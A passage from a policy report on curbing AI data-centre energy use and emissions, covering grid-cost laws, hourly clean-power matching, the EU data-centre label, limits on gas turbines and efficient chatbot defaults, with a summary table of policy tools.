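Electricity tariffs have made more political progress. A US law signed on 3 December 2026 requires large computing customers to pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them, according to *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026). The federal energy regulator has 90 days to propose detailed rules, and much of the law's effect will depend on which costs it assigns. In September the House of Representatives had passed a bill with a similar aim, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 votes to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill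 to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). California now makes data centres pay for the infrastructure that serves them and for a larger share of wildfire costs (Lawrence, 2026, *California tightens oversight of data center energy use, grid costs*).

These rules are popular because they protect household bills. They are a weak environmental policy, since a data centre can pay for all the grid equipment it needs and still run on coal power. They could also increase pollution, because a company that faces a high charge for using the grid has more reason to install its own gas turbines.

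### Clean-power rules

Clean-power rules target the carbon emitted per unit of energy. They can require a company's clean-power claims to match what happens on the grid, or directly restrict the fuel a data centre burns.

Hourly matching would require a data centre's owner to match its electricity use with clean power generated in the same hour. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour, and its owner contracts for solar farms that generate 400 megawatt-hours an hour for six hours a day. Over a year, the solar farms generate as much electricity as the data centre uses, so the owner can claim 100% clean power under annual matching. But the solar farms cover the data centre's use for only six hours a day, or 25% of the time. An hourly rule would push the owner to add wind, batteries or nuclear power.

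Advocates of stricter rules want the power to come from new plants as well as to match the time of use. A certificate from a 50-year-old dam can match a data centre's use at 3 a.m. without reducing emissions, because the dam would have generated the electricity anyway.

The EU's data-centre label has two indicators for green electricity. The basic one accepts certificates from any connected electricity market, regardless of when the electricity was generated. The stricter one counts only electricity from new plants, and it must be generated when the data centre uses it. Neither indicator affects the label's A-to-G grades, so a data centre could earn two As while running on fossil power. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) criticises the role of certificates in the rating.

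Even the definition of clean power is contentious. The European Commission postponed its data center sustainability label in June 2026 because of a dispute over nuclear power, according to *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026). The July draft settled the dispute by listing nuclear separately from renewables.

When the GHG Protocol proposed hourly matching, companies and industry groups were the main opponents. Their best argument is cost. The last few hours are the hardest to cover, and a company that can't reach 100% may stop trying. Requiring a share that rises over time would reduce that risk. Hourly matching can already be measured, since Google publishes its hourly figure, which was 65% in 2025.

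Limits on on-site gas turbines would work faster and address a more visible harm. The simplest would remove the exemption for "temporary" turbines and require catalysts that destroy nitrogen oxides, though the catalysts wouldn't reduce carbon dioxide. A national rule would work better than state rules, because a state gets the investment while much of the pollution crosses its border, so it may be reluctant to act alone. Civil rights and environmental groups have fought the turbines in Southaven. Companies that can't wait years for a grid connection would lose the most from a ban.

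### Product defaults

Companies could save a lot of electricity by changing a chatbot's defaults. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) compared the size, test scores and popularity of models for common AI tasks. It estimated that if everyone used an efficient model with nearly the best score, AI would use 27.8% less electricity, a saving of 31.9 TWh in 2025. If everyone used the highest-scoring model instead, consumption would rise by 111%.

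The energy saved by using smaller models ranged from 1% to 98% depending on the task. For generating text, a model with 8 billion parameters got the same rounded score as one with 73 billion and used less than a quarter of the energy, though test scores are a rough guide to user satisfaction. The study makes a good case for trying small models first, but its worldwide saving of 27.8% doesn't apply directly to chatbots because it includes tasks such as recognising speech and sorting images.

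Trying a small model first usually saves energy, even if users often reject its answers. In the earlier worked example, a small model used 0.06 Wh per answer and a large one 0.31 Wh. If half the users rejected the small model's answer and asked the large one, the average would be about 0.22 Wh, still 30% below using the large model alone. The saving disappears only if about four in five users ask again, and users would probably switch to a competitor long before the rate got that high.

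Reserving reasoning for hard questions could save more. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) describes tests by the AI Energy Score project in which models used 100 times as much power on average with reasoning as without it. The increase was only sevenfold in the tests of a small Qwen model, so the ratio varies a lot between models. At the more cautious averages from the Microsoft study, reducing the share of long queries from one in ten to one in 20 would cut a chatbot's electricity use by nearly 30%, far more than any realistic improvement in Google's PUE could.

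An opt-in is easiest to justify for AI answers in search, because many people never asked for them. If a search engine that answered every search with AI switched to doing so only on request, and users requested AI answers for a fifth of their searches, the electricity used for those answers would fall by 80%. Some people would take their questions to a chatbot instead, which would offset part of the reduction.

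Klesel and Messer, who tested energy information, also suggest making the small model the default or routing each question to the smallest model that can handle it, and letting users override the choice. Companies like routing too, because it saves them money. They are much less likely to accept limits on AI answers in search, because they regard those answers as essential to competing with chatbots. Users accept frugal options more readily than restrictions. In the survey by Patkar and colleagues, 69% wanted an energy-efficient mode, but only 30% supported limits on use.

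Governments have regulated defaults before. EU rules for household dishwashers make the eco programme the default. A similar rule for chatbots could require reasoning to be off until the user or a router turns it on. But a company could comply and still set its router to send half of all questions to the reasoning model. A regulator would need to know what share of queries goes to that model, and no company publishes that figure.

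Of these policies, default settings could probably reduce chatbots' electricity use the most, while carbon prices and clean-power rules could probably do the most to make that electricity cleaner.

| Tool | Factor it acts on | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy information for users | Tokens per query, energy per token | Moderate for a single choice, weak for lasting savings | Users reject slower or weaker answers |
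| Energy labels for models | Energy per token, tokens per query | Weak: ratings exist, but their effect on buyers is unknown | Ratings ignore answer quality and depend on the test |
| Standards for data centres | Energy per token, water per unit of energy | Strong that overhead can fall, weak on the effect of rules | They miss the chips and models |
| Standards for models or services | Energy per token, tokens per query | Strong for appliances, none for chatbots | No agreed measure of equal quality, and limits date quickly |
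| Carbon price | Carbon per unit of energy | Strong for power plants, untested for chatbots | Data centres can move abroad |
| Water charges | Water per unit of energy | Weak | Water use can shift to power plants |
| Electricity tariffs for large users | None directly; they change who pays | Too new to judge | They can encourage on-site gas |
| Hourly matching with new clean power | Carbon per unit of energy | Moderate: the logic is sound, but experience is limited | High cost may put companies off |
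| Limits on on-site gas | Air pollution per unit of energy | Strong for catalysts | Pollution crosses state borders |
| Product defaults | Tokens per query, energy per token, queries per user | Moderate: large estimated savings, no published company trial | Outsiders can't check what the router does |
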